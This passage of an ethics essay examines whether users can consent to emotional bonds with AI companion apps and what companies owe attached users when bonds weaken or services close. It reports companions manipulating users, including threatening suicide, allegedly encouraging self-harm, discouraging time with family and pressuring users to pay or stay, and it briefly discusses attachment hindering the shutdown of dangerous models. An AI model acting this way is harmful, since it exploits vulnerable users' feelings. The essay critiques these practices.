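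The trials recruited adults, so they provide no direct evidence about adolescents. In the Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, which De Freitas summarises, about a third had taken a serious matter to an AI companion instead of to another person, and 31% found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with friends. These answers do not show harm, since a teenager may have good reasons to tell a chatbot something before telling anyone at school. But finding no effect in adults who confide in a chatbot for a month is weak reassurance about teenagers, because those adults have usually already learned how to keep a friend, while a 14-year-old may still be learning.

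Evidence is hardest to get about people who choose companion apps for themselves. Random assignment makes a trial's groups comparable, but it gives companions to people who may never have wanted one. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues also had short, scheduled conversations, were paid to take part, had safeguards that included a button for reporting harm, and were not sold extra messages. The people most at risk from a companion app may be those who seek one out, talk to it for hours at night and pay to continue. Studies that follow such people cannot easily separate the app's effects from the effects of whatever led them to use it.

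Researchers could learn more by removing one bonding feature, such as unprompted messages saying that the companion misses the user, for a randomly chosen group of existing users. This would be better than randomly asking users to stop using the companion for a month, because those who stopped would probably miss it, and a fall in their wellbeing might reflect that loss rather than any benefit the companion had provided. Companies already test features this way to see which ones bring people back. They could also ask the same users, six months later, how often they see their friends.

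## Whether users can consent to being bonded

Someone who downloads a companion app accepts a risk whose size nobody yet knows. Adults may take such risks with their own lives, as they do when they marry. But the user's agreement must also justify the company's deliberate influence on her feelings. Dougherty (2021) explains in *Consent* that this kind of consent releases other people from duties they would otherwise have. For example, a patient's consent permits a surgeon to perform an operation that would otherwise be an assault.

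Valid consent is informed, voluntary, given by someone competent, and open to withdrawal. An emotional bond makes the last condition especially hard to meet, because someone who has become attached may no longer want to withdraw.

### A company in place of the second partner

Savulescu and Sandberg require both partners to choose a love drug freely and with full knowledge of its foreseeable effects. The clearest breach is coercion, where one partner forces the other to stay. They also describe a milder case, in which one spouse wants a deeper attachment and the other thinks it is deep enough, or would rather let the relationship fade. Requiring both to agree offers limited protection because, as they admit, "the ties of a relationship limit the ability and will to disagree". A wife might take the drug because her husband would see refusal as a sign that she has stopped trying. They reply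 that couples have the same conflict over marriage therapy, and that therapists manage it with professional ethics and tact.

When a couple agree to take a love drug together, their choice is fair partly because the drug affects them both. A husband who proposes it will have his own feelings altered and must live in the marriage that results. Nothing in the app replaces this shared exposure, since the company's staff don't become attached to the user and the character can't agree to anything on its own behalf.

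Users remain emotionally attached to their companions, however. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her AI companion every morning that she loved him. He kept asking whether she meant it or stayed only because he met some need of hers, and she kept swearing that she meant it. Someone in her position could find it hard to refuse a new feature or a higher price if her companion asked her to accept it.

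Medicine may be a better model than marriage for consent to a bond with an AI companion. In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger (2024) considers whether doctors need more demanding consent than spouses do, because doctors have a duty of care toward vulnerable patients who know less than they do. The maker of a companion app has much of the doctor's advantage in knowledge, since it can see how thousands of earlier users responded, but it usually hasn't accepted a duty of care. That is a good reason to ask more of its consent process than people ask of each other when they start dating.

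### What a user can know beforehand

A user can know that she is talking to a machine without knowing how its design will affect her feelings. The young woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide knew that it was an AI. But it was based on a character with a mental illness from a book she didn't know, and it seemed like a gentleman at first. Another participant in the same study had been using Replika as a tool. When she said she worried she would die alone with her cats, it told her that she would meet many people, "and you have me". She said the companion suddenly became more like a person to her, which a notice that Replika is an AI would not have prepared her for.

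Companies could disclose more than they do. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (2025) argues that people should give informed consent to companion robots even though companionship isn't a medical treatment, and that they need to learn about the robot's purpose, capabilities and risks. For an app, this would mean explaining that its memory and warm manner tend to make people attached to it, and that the company earns more if they keep using it.

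Some effects may be impossible to explain in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and changes her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* adds falling in love for the first time.

Both changes make it hard to choose rationally. A standard way to choose is to estimate how good each possible outcome would be, weight it by its probability, and pick the option with the highest total. Someone who can't imagine an outcome can't estimate how good it would be for her. And if the experience will change what she wants, it is unclear whether she should judge the outcome by her present preferences or her future ones. A woman who now values her free evenings might be delighted a year later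 to spend all of them with her AI companion.

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood, and Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar point about babysitting. By the same reasoning, a person who has been in love, or has missed the characters of a long novel, has some idea of what a bond with a chatbot might be like. Nomy Arpaly attributes the difficulty to poor imagination. People also overrate their own imagination and so ignore what others tell them. Users of AI companions seem likely to make this mistake. According to *The Ethics of Artificial Intimacy*, on the Blog of the APA, many heavily engaged users say they began by experimenting for fun and were slowly captivated.

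Statistics about other users may not tell a person how an AI companion would affect her. Sarah Moss illustrates the problem with childbirth. If half of all mothers describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, the 50% figure doesn't apply to a pregnant woman who plans to decline one. Similarly, a company could tell users that in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, roughly one extra person in 23 began to want the AI more while liking it less. But a lonely woman who seeks out a companion at midnight may have little in common with the people in the trial, and nobody has published a figure for users like her.

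Savulescu and Sandberg ask only that people know the foreseeable consequences, which seems to avoid Paul's problem. But a company can foresee effects that a user may not. If the company's tests show that a feature makes lonely users stay up later, the company can foresee that effect, and a user can't be properly informed unless the company tells her about it.

Villiger's solution to Paul's problem concerns psychedelic therapy, where patients can't imagine the experience they are agreeing to. He argues that they can often consent anyway, because they know that they want to escape their present condition and that the treatment is an effective way to do so. This argument applies only partly to AI companions. A lonely user knows that she wants to be less lonely, and she has good evidence that talking to a companion will make her feel better tonight. She has no comparable evidence that she will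 be less lonely in a month, so she can give well-informed consent to using the companion for short-term comfort, but not as a cure for her loneliness.

Companions are also easier to consent to than psychedelics because love changes people gradually, whereas a single dose can change someone's outlook at once. Villiger notes that people can reconsider at each stage of a gradual change and stop if they dislike where it is going. Caporuscio (2026) argues in *The trip is not the transformation* that even psychedelic therapy works this way, since the session only makes change possible and lasting change comes from choices that patients make afterwards "with a clear head".

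The argument is weakest at that phrase when applied to AI companions. After a psychedelic session, the patient goes home and makes her choices without the drug. A user makes hers while still talking to the companion that is influencing her, and it may comment on whether she should stop. Someone falling in love also makes choices under the other person's influence, and nobody concludes that she can't consent to a third date. But a companion's developer, unlike her date, may have tested thousands of ways to keep people coming back.

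### Loneliness and the freedom to refuse

In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari ask whether people can meaningfully consent to an AI relationship "when for many the alternative is nothing at all". They suspect that the allure of AI companions may make consent illusory.

The lack of a good alternative can't be enough to invalidate consent. A patient whose only hope is a dangerous operation has no good alternative either, and surgeons rightly accept her consent. If desperation invalidated consent, the people who most needed the operation could not have it. Coercion is different because the person who coerces makes the alternative worse. If the patient's family threaten to cut her off unless she agrees to the operation, her consent is invalid. A company that finds a user already lonely has not threatened her.

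A company can leave a lonely user free to refuse an offer and still use her loneliness improperly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, though they disagree about how to recognise it. *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) discusses a Dr. Khan, who wants to use research on how people make decisions to persuade them to join a study. Dr. Khan neither coerces them nor offers an excessive reward, so any objection has to be that the recruitment is manipulative. A lonely user who sees a yearly subscription on an ordinary payment page is free to refuse it. If her AI companion offers the subscription just after she has described a miserable weekend, her consent is weaker, even if the price and product are the same.

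Pressure can also shape what people want, so that they later agree sincerely. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines a guest who admires an ornament. The owner offers it as a gift because her family punished her in childhood whenever she wanted anything for herself. Her generosity is now genuine and she endorses it, but taking the ornament still seems somewhat wrong.

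Pettigrew contrasts the ornament's owner with Holt, who never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and an unjust society. Raising the child changes Holt's mind, and imaginative games that once looked dull now seem to bring the two of them closer. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective. In Pettigrew's view, the difference is that Holt's preferences came from paying attention to what raising a child is like, which left room to reach a different conclusion, while the ornament's owner learned to want whatever kept her from being punished.

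Pettigrew is writing about unjust social pressure, but his contrast is useful for companion apps. A user resembles Holt if she renews her subscription because she has enjoyed six months of conversations. She is more like the owner of the ornament if her companion sulks whenever she goes out and she gradually comes to prefer staying in.

He also discusses people who form a preference because their society has given them a poor range of ideas. They may be free to think for themselves but have too few ideas to draw on. The parents of one of Chen and Hiniker's participants opposed her going to a concert. Her companion told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if other people didn't understand her. One such remark is harmless and may have been accurate. But a companion that said this about everyone in her life would narrow the range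 of advice she could use to decide whether to keep it.

### Minors and people in crisis

The *Ethics of Artificial Intimacy* essay describes lawsuits brought by the families of young users. Sewell Seltzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. In a Texas case, a 15-year-old autistic boy grew attached to a character called Shonie, which allegedly encouraged self-harm. These cases can't show how common such harm is. The argument about consent doesn't depend on them, because a 14-year-old would be a poor judge of whether to form such a bond even if no harm followed.

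Whether someone is competent to consent depends on what they are deciding. A 14-year-old can choose to read a novel about a jealous lover but can't agree to marry. Using a companion that helps with homework in a friendly voice is more like reading the novel, but it becomes more like marriage if the companion declares its love and objects when the child sees friends. Parents can give permission on a child's behalf, as they do for medical treatment. But parents who approve an operation know roughly what the surgeon will do, and they don't have that knowledge of what an app will say to their child.

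Adults in crisis raise a different problem because their difficulty is usually temporary. A man whose wife died last week may understand a warning and still be unable to weigh it against the relief of being answered at three in the morning. He should be able to have the conversation, but the company can wait a month before asking him to buy a year's subscription.

*Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (2025) identifies young people, socially isolated adults and people in crisis as especially vulnerable to emotional exploitation. Grouping them makes sense for assessing risk, but not for assessing competence to consent. An isolated adult can usually understand and weigh a decision as well as anyone else. Villiger mentions a widely accepted requirement that theories of decision-making capacity count most ordinary adults as capable most of the time. A theory that disqualified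 lonely people would insult them and come close to failing that requirement.

### When the bond weakens the wish to leave

A user can withdraw her consent by deleting the app, which seems easy, but attachment makes her less likely to want to. This alone can't invalidate her consent, because a happy marriage also makes people less likely to want a divorce, and their consent to the marriage is still valid.

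A better question is whether a user can still act on a decision to leave or cut back. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) distinguishes affection, which may make someone want to return to a conversation, from emotional dependence, which also concerns how much control she keeps over her use. A user who considers leaving and decides she would rather stay has kept that control. The man who resolved to leave Kindroid but went back because his companions looked so lifelike had partly lost it, although the company had not stopped him from leaving.

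Consent is harder to assess for users who may never consider leaving because they have come to consult their companion about such decisions. They would feel no conflict and would report being satisfied in a survey, but they could withdraw their consent only in the formal sense that the product allowed them to leave.

### One user under four arrangements

Nora, a hypothetical user, is 34 and has moved to a new city after a divorce. She downloads a companion app called Theo. She is competent, knows that Theo is an AI, and is lonely in the evenings. The company that makes it could ask for her consent in several ways.

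**Consent at sign-up.** When Nora signs up in January, she ticks a box saying that Theo, her AI companion, may express affection and that some people become attached. This is better than nothing, and Theo has the least influence over her at this point, but she also has the least idea of what she is agreeing to. According to Dougherty, one of the main questions about consent is what determines which actions it permits. If the company lets Theo start sending unprompted messages in May, it can't reasonably treat the box she ticked in January as permission.

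**Renewed consent.** In April the company asks for Nora's consent again, on a plain screen rather than in Theo's voice. It shows her how many hours she has spent with him, explains which features encouraged this, and lets her switch any of them off. She now knows what the bond is like, so much of Paul's difficulty no longer applies. However, she is also attached, and may tap "continue" without reading. Asking her after a week's break would give a more independent answer, but the break could be painful. The company should at least let her refuse one feature without losing Theo, because if she had to accept everything or lose him, her answer would mostly reflect her attachment.

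A warmth control would let Nora set how affectionate Theo is, so she could make him less affectionate without giving him up. Users already want this sort of influence. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes the "steering strategies" with which people create their AI companions, maintain them and recover them when a platform changes. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment was highest at a middling level of warmth and lower at the maximum. If the same holds for Theo, Nora might change him from very affectionate to fairly affectionate to weaken the bond, and strengthen it instead. The label would have to tell her how each setting tends to affect people as well as how Theo will sound. The company would still choose the default setting, which many users would never change.

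A user can commit in advance to limits on a bond. In January, Nora tells the app that Theo must not message her after eleven, must never ask her to stay when she says goodbye, and must stop after an hour a day. Savulescu and Sandberg suggested that couples entering a covenant marriage could commit themselves to taking love drugs if the marriage ran into trouble, whereas Nora commits herself to limiting her attachment. Suppose that in June she wants to remove the one-hour limit. Perhaps Theo has worn down her judgement, or perhaps, like Holt, she has learned something from experience that she didn't know when she set the limit. Nobody can tell which from the request alone. Delaying the change by a few days would respect both possibilities, because a considered wish will usually last that long and an impulse often won't.

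Commitments to stay deserve more suspicion than commitments to cut back. Savulescu and Sandberg warn that making divorce harder would trap more people in loveless or toxic marriages. Nora can still leave if she promises to limit her time with Theo, but a discounted three-year contract makes leaving expensive, and she has to sign it before she knows what she is committing to.

The four arrangements work best together. At sign-up Nora learns what kind of product she is choosing, and the April screen lets her judge it from experience. The control gives her options short of leaving, and the limits protect decisions she made before she was attached. All four depend on the company telling her honestly what Theo's features do.

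### Agreeing to be manipulated

People do consent to being manipulated, though this may seem impossible if manipulation undermines consent. The political theorist Martin Wilkinson says he would have been glad if an employer had enrolled him in a pension by default, since he took eight years to join one himself. He thinks people who agree to such a nudge may be manipulated without any violation of their autonomy.

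The most carefully developed example comes from research on placebos. Researchers often have to mislead participants, because a sugar pill works partly through what people expect of it. In one study, carried out by the patients' regular doctor, 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome were told they were testing drugs of proven effect, although some of the treatments were inert. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, object that such deception deprives people of the chance to decide whether to take part in deceptive research, and that explaining everything afterwards doesn't undo the wrong.

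Their alternative is "authorized deception". Before anyone enrols, the researchers say that they have deliberately misdescribed part of the study and will explain the deception at the end. They also say that an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the consent form describes the main risks accurately. Participants therefore agree to be deceived without knowing what the deception is.

Such a warning may not ruin the effect. Martin and Katz tested this with 40 adults in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*. They presented an ordinary moisturiser as a new painkilling cream and made it seem to work by secretly lowering the heat of a probe while people wore the cream. They then applied equal heat with the "painkiller" and with a control cream. On an 11-point scale, people who had been warned rated the pain 1.05 points lower with the "painkiller", compared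 with 1.40 points lower for people who had not been warned. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, though a study this small could have missed a real one. Most of those who were warned were glad of it.

Some placebos work without deception. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch et al., 2025) combined 60 trials in which people knew their treatment contained no active drug. On average, they did better than the comparison groups by 0.35 standard deviations, a small effect. The effect appeared in self-reports but not in objective measurements. That limitation matters less for companionship, since loneliness is a feeling that people report. If the comparison with placebos holds, an AI companion might comfort users who know exactly how it works.

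Alfano, however, points out in *Placebo Effects and Informed Consent* that when expectations produce part of a treatment's effect, informing the patient changes the treatment, and he takes this as support for authorized deception. A companion company could make the same argument for keeping quiet about its methods, but it would then need safeguards like the researchers'. It has no independent committee checking that it has disclosed the risks, and it rarely tells a user afterwards why her companion said what it did.

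A person can consent to an influence for one purpose only, as hypnosis shows. Pettigrew uses involuntary hypnosis as his example of a method that leaves no room for free agency. But a smoker who asks a hypnotist to help him quit has chosen the aim. If the hypnotist also uses the hypnosis to suggest that he book ten more sessions, the smoker has not consented to that, even though he agreed to be hypnotised.

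Almost nobody minds the deception in stage magic. *Music as Misdirection* (2023) observes that the magician is honest about deceiving the audience, and Rappert (2022) explains in *Performing Deception* that people in the theatre know that what they seem to be watching is impossible. They have agreed to be fooled about where the coin went, but that agreement doesn't extend to the price of the ticket, and it wouldn't excuse a magician who kept a spectator's watch.

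Films depend on secrecy even less than magic does. A magician remarks in *On the Ethics of Conjuring* that watching an actor being made up as an alien doesn't spoil *Star Trek*. AI companions seem closer to films than to magic, because users who know that a program is generating the affection still enjoy it and become attached. So a company can't usually claim that it must hide its methods to give users what they came for. If a feature does depend on secrecy, that is some evidence that it serves the company rather than the user. The promise of "one more thing" at the end of a conversation seems to depend partly on secrecy.

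In each example, people agree to a kind of influence without agreeing to every use of it. Having to approve each affectionate remark before reading it would spoil the conversation for a user, just as stopping a film before every sad scene to get viewers' permission would spoil the film. General consent is therefore enough for most of what a companion says, provided that the user knows the purpose she is agreeing to and can step outside the fiction when she wants.

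Nora has asked for a companion who will be fond of her, and that includes Theo saying "I missed you" when she opens the app after work. But if the company has found that lonely users extend their subscriptions when their companion seems anxious, and it makes Theo seem anxious the week before Nora's subscription expires, it is using the same kind of influence for a purpose she never accepted. She could accept it, and a few people might tick a box that said "Theo may act hurt to encourage you to renew". Their consent would be hard to dismiss. If a company would be embarrassed to print that sentence, though, it has reason to doubt that its users have agreed to the practice.

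### The case for letting adults choose

A demanding standard of consent can become a way of overruling people. Adults marry, have children and move abroad with much less information than an ideal consent form would contain, and they don't legally have to prove that they aren't lonely. If these choices are valid, a woman who chooses an AI companion can fairly ask why her choice needs closer scrutiny. Unlike a prospective parent, she can also try it for an evening before deciding.

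Many users say they have gained a great deal from their companions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found that nearly a quarter of the discussions it examined concerned therapeutic or transformative experiences, which members credited to their companions. People who post there are likely to be enthusiasts, and they can't know how they would have fared without a companion, but neither can outsiders. When the evidence about the average effect of companions is this uncertain, an adult's judgement about her own life deserves more weight.

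The strongest version of this argument concerns people with few alternatives. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants is autistic and feels that his family doesn't understand his autism. His Kindroid companion told him that its own family had seemed to hate its autism too. He feels that he and the companion can relate to each other, says it helps his mental health, and thinks it is worth the $40 he pays. He presumably knows that the companion never had a family. Taking it away to protect his autonomy would overrule his considered judgement about his own money and distress, and would give him nothing in return.

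He also decided to leave Kindroid and couldn't. This complicates the liberal case but doesn't defeat it. People often value something yet wish they were less drawn to it, and others usually respond by helping them carry out their own decisions rather than deciding for them. A liberal can consistently support Nora's time limits and oppose a ban on Theo.

### Why consent does not excuse exploitation

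Suppose a tow-truck driver finds a motorist stranded in a snowstorm and charges her $3,000 for a tow that normally costs $150. She is competent, knows the price and would rather pay than freeze. Her consent is valid, and both end up better off than if he had driven past. Most people would still say he exploited her, because he used her desperation to get terms nobody would otherwise accept.

A companion company can exploit a user even when her consent is valid. Her consent means the company didn't influence her feelings without permission, but it doesn't settle whether the company treats her fairly once she is attached. If her AI boyfriend starts a quarrel and she has to buy more messages to make up with him, she may pay willingly and know exactly what she is paying for. But the company is charging her to relieve distress that its own product caused. That is worse than a tow-truck driver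 overcharging a motorist stranded in a snowstorm, because the driver didn't cause the storm.

Defenders of the liberal view can reply that if the exploited user is still better off than she would be with no companion, forbidding the deal would harm the person it was meant to protect. Likewise, the motorist doesn't want the law to send the truck away. This is a serious objection to banning companions for lonely adults, but it doesn't justify the terms. The motorist would be better off still if the driver charged $150, and the user would be better off with the same companion and no staged quarrels. The reply succeeds only if the company couldn't afford to offer the product on fairer terms, which the company should have to show.

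A company can also exploit lonely users without deliberately targeting them. If it optimises its system for revenue, and lonely users pay the most to keep a companion happy, the system may learn to put the most pressure on them. The company would then be profiting from their loneliness, and could have found this out by checking who was paying.

Designing a product to make children bond with it is objectionable even if the terms are fair, because children can't give valid consent. A 14-year-old can't authorise a company to make her fall in love with its product, however gently it does so and however little it charges. Adults can consent to this, but the company then owes them a product that keeps serving the purpose for which they agreed to it.

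## Ending a bond, and what companies owe attached users

An adult who freely started a relationship with an AI companion may later decide to give it up and find that she can't. Some of the philosophers who defended love drugs considered the same problem in human relationships and argued for drugs that would help people fall out of love. AI companions add a problem that marriages don't have, because the company that runs a companion can change or end the relationship for all its users at once.

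### The case for anti-love drugs

An anti-love drug is a substance meant to weaken or end lust, attraction or attachment. In *If I Could Just Stop Loving You*, Earp, Wudarczyk and colleagues (2013) argue that taking one is sometimes permissible, and that refusing it to someone could be inhumane. Their main example is Bonnie, a Canadian newlywed whose story comes from a journalist's account. Her husband Rob beat her in the face and broke one of her fingers. He wept and apologised, and she loved him so much that she believed it wouldn't happen again. Over the next two months he beat her constantly. Part of her wanted to leave, but whenever he turned remorseful and romantic she fell in love with him again.

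Philosophers distinguish first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires about which desires to have or act on, such as wanting to be rid of the craving. On Earp and colleagues' reading, Bonnie had a second-order desire to leave and her love for Rob stood in its way. They think a drug would be easiest to justify for someone in her position, and they set out four conditions:

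1. The love is clearly harmful and needs to end one way or another.
2. The person would want the drug, so that giving it to her would not violate her consent.
3. The drug would help her follow her higher-order goals instead of her lower-order feelings.
4. She might be psychologically unable to overcome those feelings without it.

The fourth condition addresses the objection that people should first try ordinary methods, such as avoiding the loved one, deleting old emails or, as Ovid advised, dwelling on their faults. These methods are probably safer than a drug and give people a better chance of understanding what went wrong.

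Earp and colleagues propose the fourth condition but doubt that it is fair, since someone might be able to get over a harmful love unaided, but only after long and severe suffering. Critics of biotechnology reply that suffering can teach people things they could not have foreseen, while its defenders reply that it sometimes teaches nothing. Earp and colleagues set no threshold, though they expect that Bonnie could have justified taking the drug long before the worst of the violence. Their doubt seems right, because nobody asks patients to prove that they couldn't endure an operation without an anaesthetic. The condition works better as a reason to try safer methods first than as a test that someone must pass.

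The drugs are mostly speculative. Female prairie voles injected with a drug that blocks either oxytocin or dopamine did not come to prefer the males they mated with. Males that had already bonded guarded their mates less after researchers blocked dopamine in part of the brain. The oxytocin result is harder to interpret now that biologists have bred voles that bond without a working oxytocin receptor. In 2013, Earp and colleagues knew of no study that had tested any such drug on romantic attachment in adults. Existing drugs that reduce sexual desire tend to reduce desire for everyone, not just for one person, and all 12 patients in one study suffered complications.

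### A user who wants to stop but cannot

The man in Chen and Hiniker's study who decided to leave Kindroid but went back clearly meets the third condition, since his attachment overrode his decision. He would presumably accept help, which would meet the second. It is doubtful that he meets the first, because he also said that the app helped his mental health.

The first condition matters less for an app than for a drug. A doctor needs a serious reason to give a healthy person a drug with side effects. A user who asks an app to send fewer messages takes almost no risk, and his wish to leave is reason enough. He shouldn't have to show that the companion is harming him, just as nobody has to show that a gym is harming them to cancel a membership.

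The harm may also come from other people's attitudes. Earp and colleagues discuss people who want to be rid of same-sex desires because their religion condemns them. Earp and colleagues think society should end the prejudice, but would ultimately let a competent adult decide whether to suppress the desires. Likewise, a woman may want to stop loving her AI boyfriend mainly because her colleagues laugh at her. An app should respect her decision without suggesting that she needs a cure.

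A user may meet the fourth condition even though anyone can delete an app, because deletion destroys the character as well as the habit, and some users feel that they would be killing someone. An app could offer a gentler option in which the companion, at the user's request, stops sending unprompted messages, speaks less affectionately and leaves a day between conversations. This would be more precise than any existing drug, because it would not affect the user's feelings for anyone else. It would also be less intrusive, because most of it consists of withdrawing features the company added to create the bond.

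A product may help weaken a bond it created, and a company that engineered the bond arguably has a duty to offer this help. But the company loses money when the help works, so it could offer a "gradual goodbye" that leaves most people subscribed a year later. Outsiders could check whether the help works by comparing how many people ask for help leaving with how many of them have left six months later.

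The method of ending a bond matters too. A companion that turned cruel might drive a user away quickly, but he could come away believing that he was unlovable. Even if he had asked for help, he probably hadn't agreed to be treated cruelly.

Weakening a bond is much harder to justify when the person hasn't asked for it. Earp and colleagues consider an abused partner who has persuaded herself that the violence is acceptable and doesn't want to leave. Acting against her will could be "soft" paternalism, which means protecting someone whose capacity to decide is impaired. They would require very strong evidence of that impairment and a risk of serious, unambiguous harm. They also warn that people easily overestimate how well they know what is good for someone else.

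Few attached users would meet that standard. If a company secretly made Theo colder because Nora seemed to depend on him too much, it would be manipulating her feelings just as surely as if it had secretly made him warmer. The company couldn't excuse the secrecy by replying that it is only withdrawing an influence and never owed her affection, though that is a good reply to someone who says Theo must stay the same for ever. It could instead show Nora her hours with Theo, as on the April screen, and ask whether she wants to change anything.

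The company does not need anyone's permission to stop its own misconduct. If Theo pleads when Nora says goodbye, the company should remove the pleading even if that weakens the bond. It should also interrupt the fiction when a user seems to be in immediate danger. It has more freedom to act without permission with a 14-year-old, who could not authorise the bond.

### Relationships without a natural end

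Many friendships end without anyone deciding to end them, because people move away or have children. Knox and colleagues argue that AI companions lack such natural endpoints, so the user has to end the relationship deliberately and may feel guilty about it. They also describe the opposite problem, in which a company can discontinue a companion while its user is still attached. They propose what causes each of these traits and what harms it leads to.

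| | No natural endpoint | Vulnerability to discontinuation |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed causes | Software doesn't age; companies profit from keeping users; short design cycles leave late stages of relationships untested; designers serve immediate wishes | Companies drop products that miss their targets; companions depend on servers and support; short design cycles leave no time for contingency plans; few standards exist for moving data |
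| Proposed harms | Guilt, less autonomy, less contact with people, lost time and money | Grief, depression, feelings of deception, effort spent on rescue attempts, possibly suicide |
| Better design | A companion that grows more independent or reaches the end of its story | A plan for closure that users know about, with insurance or a commitment to release the code |

Every link in these chains is a hypothesis for researchers to test. Knox and colleagues also set a demanding standard of harm, counting a user as harmed if she is worse off than she would have been with a more responsibly designed companion, even if she is better off than with none. Since someone can nearly always imagine a more responsible design, this definition is more useful for improving products than for deciding whether to ban them.

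One cause that Knox and colleagues propose is that designers often serve users' first-order desires at the expense of their second-order ones. This closely resembles the third condition for anti-love drugs. For example, an AI companion that always responds eagerly serves a user's desire to keep talking, even if she wants to stop spending her evenings that way.

Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, died if their owners neglected them, which upset children. Others grew up, found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues suggest that an AI companion could similarly announce that it was ready to move on, or begin to act as if it wanted long periods of rest. Users who had chosen a story with an ending might enjoy this, but others might feel jilted, and Knox and colleagues admit that users may object vehemently to programmed endings. They also concede that the ways human relationships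 end often cause profound suffering, so it is unclear that AI companions should imitate them. It would be safer to let users choose an ending than to impose one.

### Companions that companies changed or closed

People mourned discontinued companions before chatbots could hold much of a conversation. In Japan, owners of Sony's AIBO robot dogs held mourning ceremonies when repair services ended. An early chatbot case is Replika's December 2020 update, which erased much of what the companions had learned about their users.

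Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, studied complaints on a Replika forum from March 2017 to 1 January 2021, reasoning that people reveal what they expected of a companion when it fails. They used keywords to select 14,081 records from about 158,000 posts and comments, then used software to score the emotional tone of each record from −1 to 1. In the weeks after the update, the number of posts tripled and the average tone fell to +0.102. Vidler and Middleweek describe the reaction as grief rather than inconvenience.

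Their most striking figure, that half of the records contained intimate language such as "I love" or "relationship", is weaker than it looks because such language was one of the categories that qualified a record for the sample. Only 976 records combined it with a fault, which by their counts is about 12% of the records that mentioned a fault. The keyword "I love" would also match comments about ordinary features, such as a new menu. The paper quotes no user comments, to protect anonymity, so readers largely cannot check its account of the grief.

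The better-known change to Replika came in February 2023, when the company abruptly removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adults outside Italy lost it too, and some took this as a romantic rejection. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts about this change and OpenAI's introduction of GPT-5 in August 2025. Many ChatGPT users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o. The study found that negative posts rose from 13% in the 30 days before the change to 38% in the 30 days after it on the Replika forum, and from 20% to 33% over the same period around GPT-5's introduction on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

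Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers counted words and did not assess anyone clinically, and people who post about chatbots on Reddit are probably more attached than most users. The ChatGPT figure may be lower because OpenAI announced its change beforehand or because ChatGPT is not sold as a romantic partner, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

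Users of the companion app Soulmate learned that it was in trouble only a few days before it closed in 2023, which at least gave them time to say goodbye to their companions. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, heard from dozens of them. They knew that their companions were not people, but one user, whom Scientific American calls Mike, said he felt he was losing the love of his life.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and then restored it for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, reports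 that over 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model and that one woman cried over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. Others tried to recreate the model, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped that model's successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It then withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Someone who had switched to GPT-5.1 when OpenAI retired GPT-4o would have had to switch again within four weeks.

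Attachment can also make it harder to withdraw a dangerous product. Knox and colleagues call this the "empathic shutdown problem" and ask whether people who care about an AI would agree to turn it off even if they believed it was dangerous. Several wrongful-death lawsuits named GPT-4o. The petition doesn't show that its signatories wanted the model despite thinking it was dangerous, but a company that expects such protests may hesitate to withdraw a model when it should.

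ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed companion services in China to comply with rules that took effect on 15 July 2026, and the closures hurt users who were already attached. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. Some users uploaded their chat histories to other apps to try to bring their companions back. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that the policy banned services "that lead to emotional dependence" and that some users said it left them with an "emotional void".

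Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down unless it found a suitable buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the buyer as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid over $32 million and is to keep the service running. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls the buyer a "mystery company". Users keep their characters but now depend on an owner they know almost nothing about.

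### Why companies remain responsible after release

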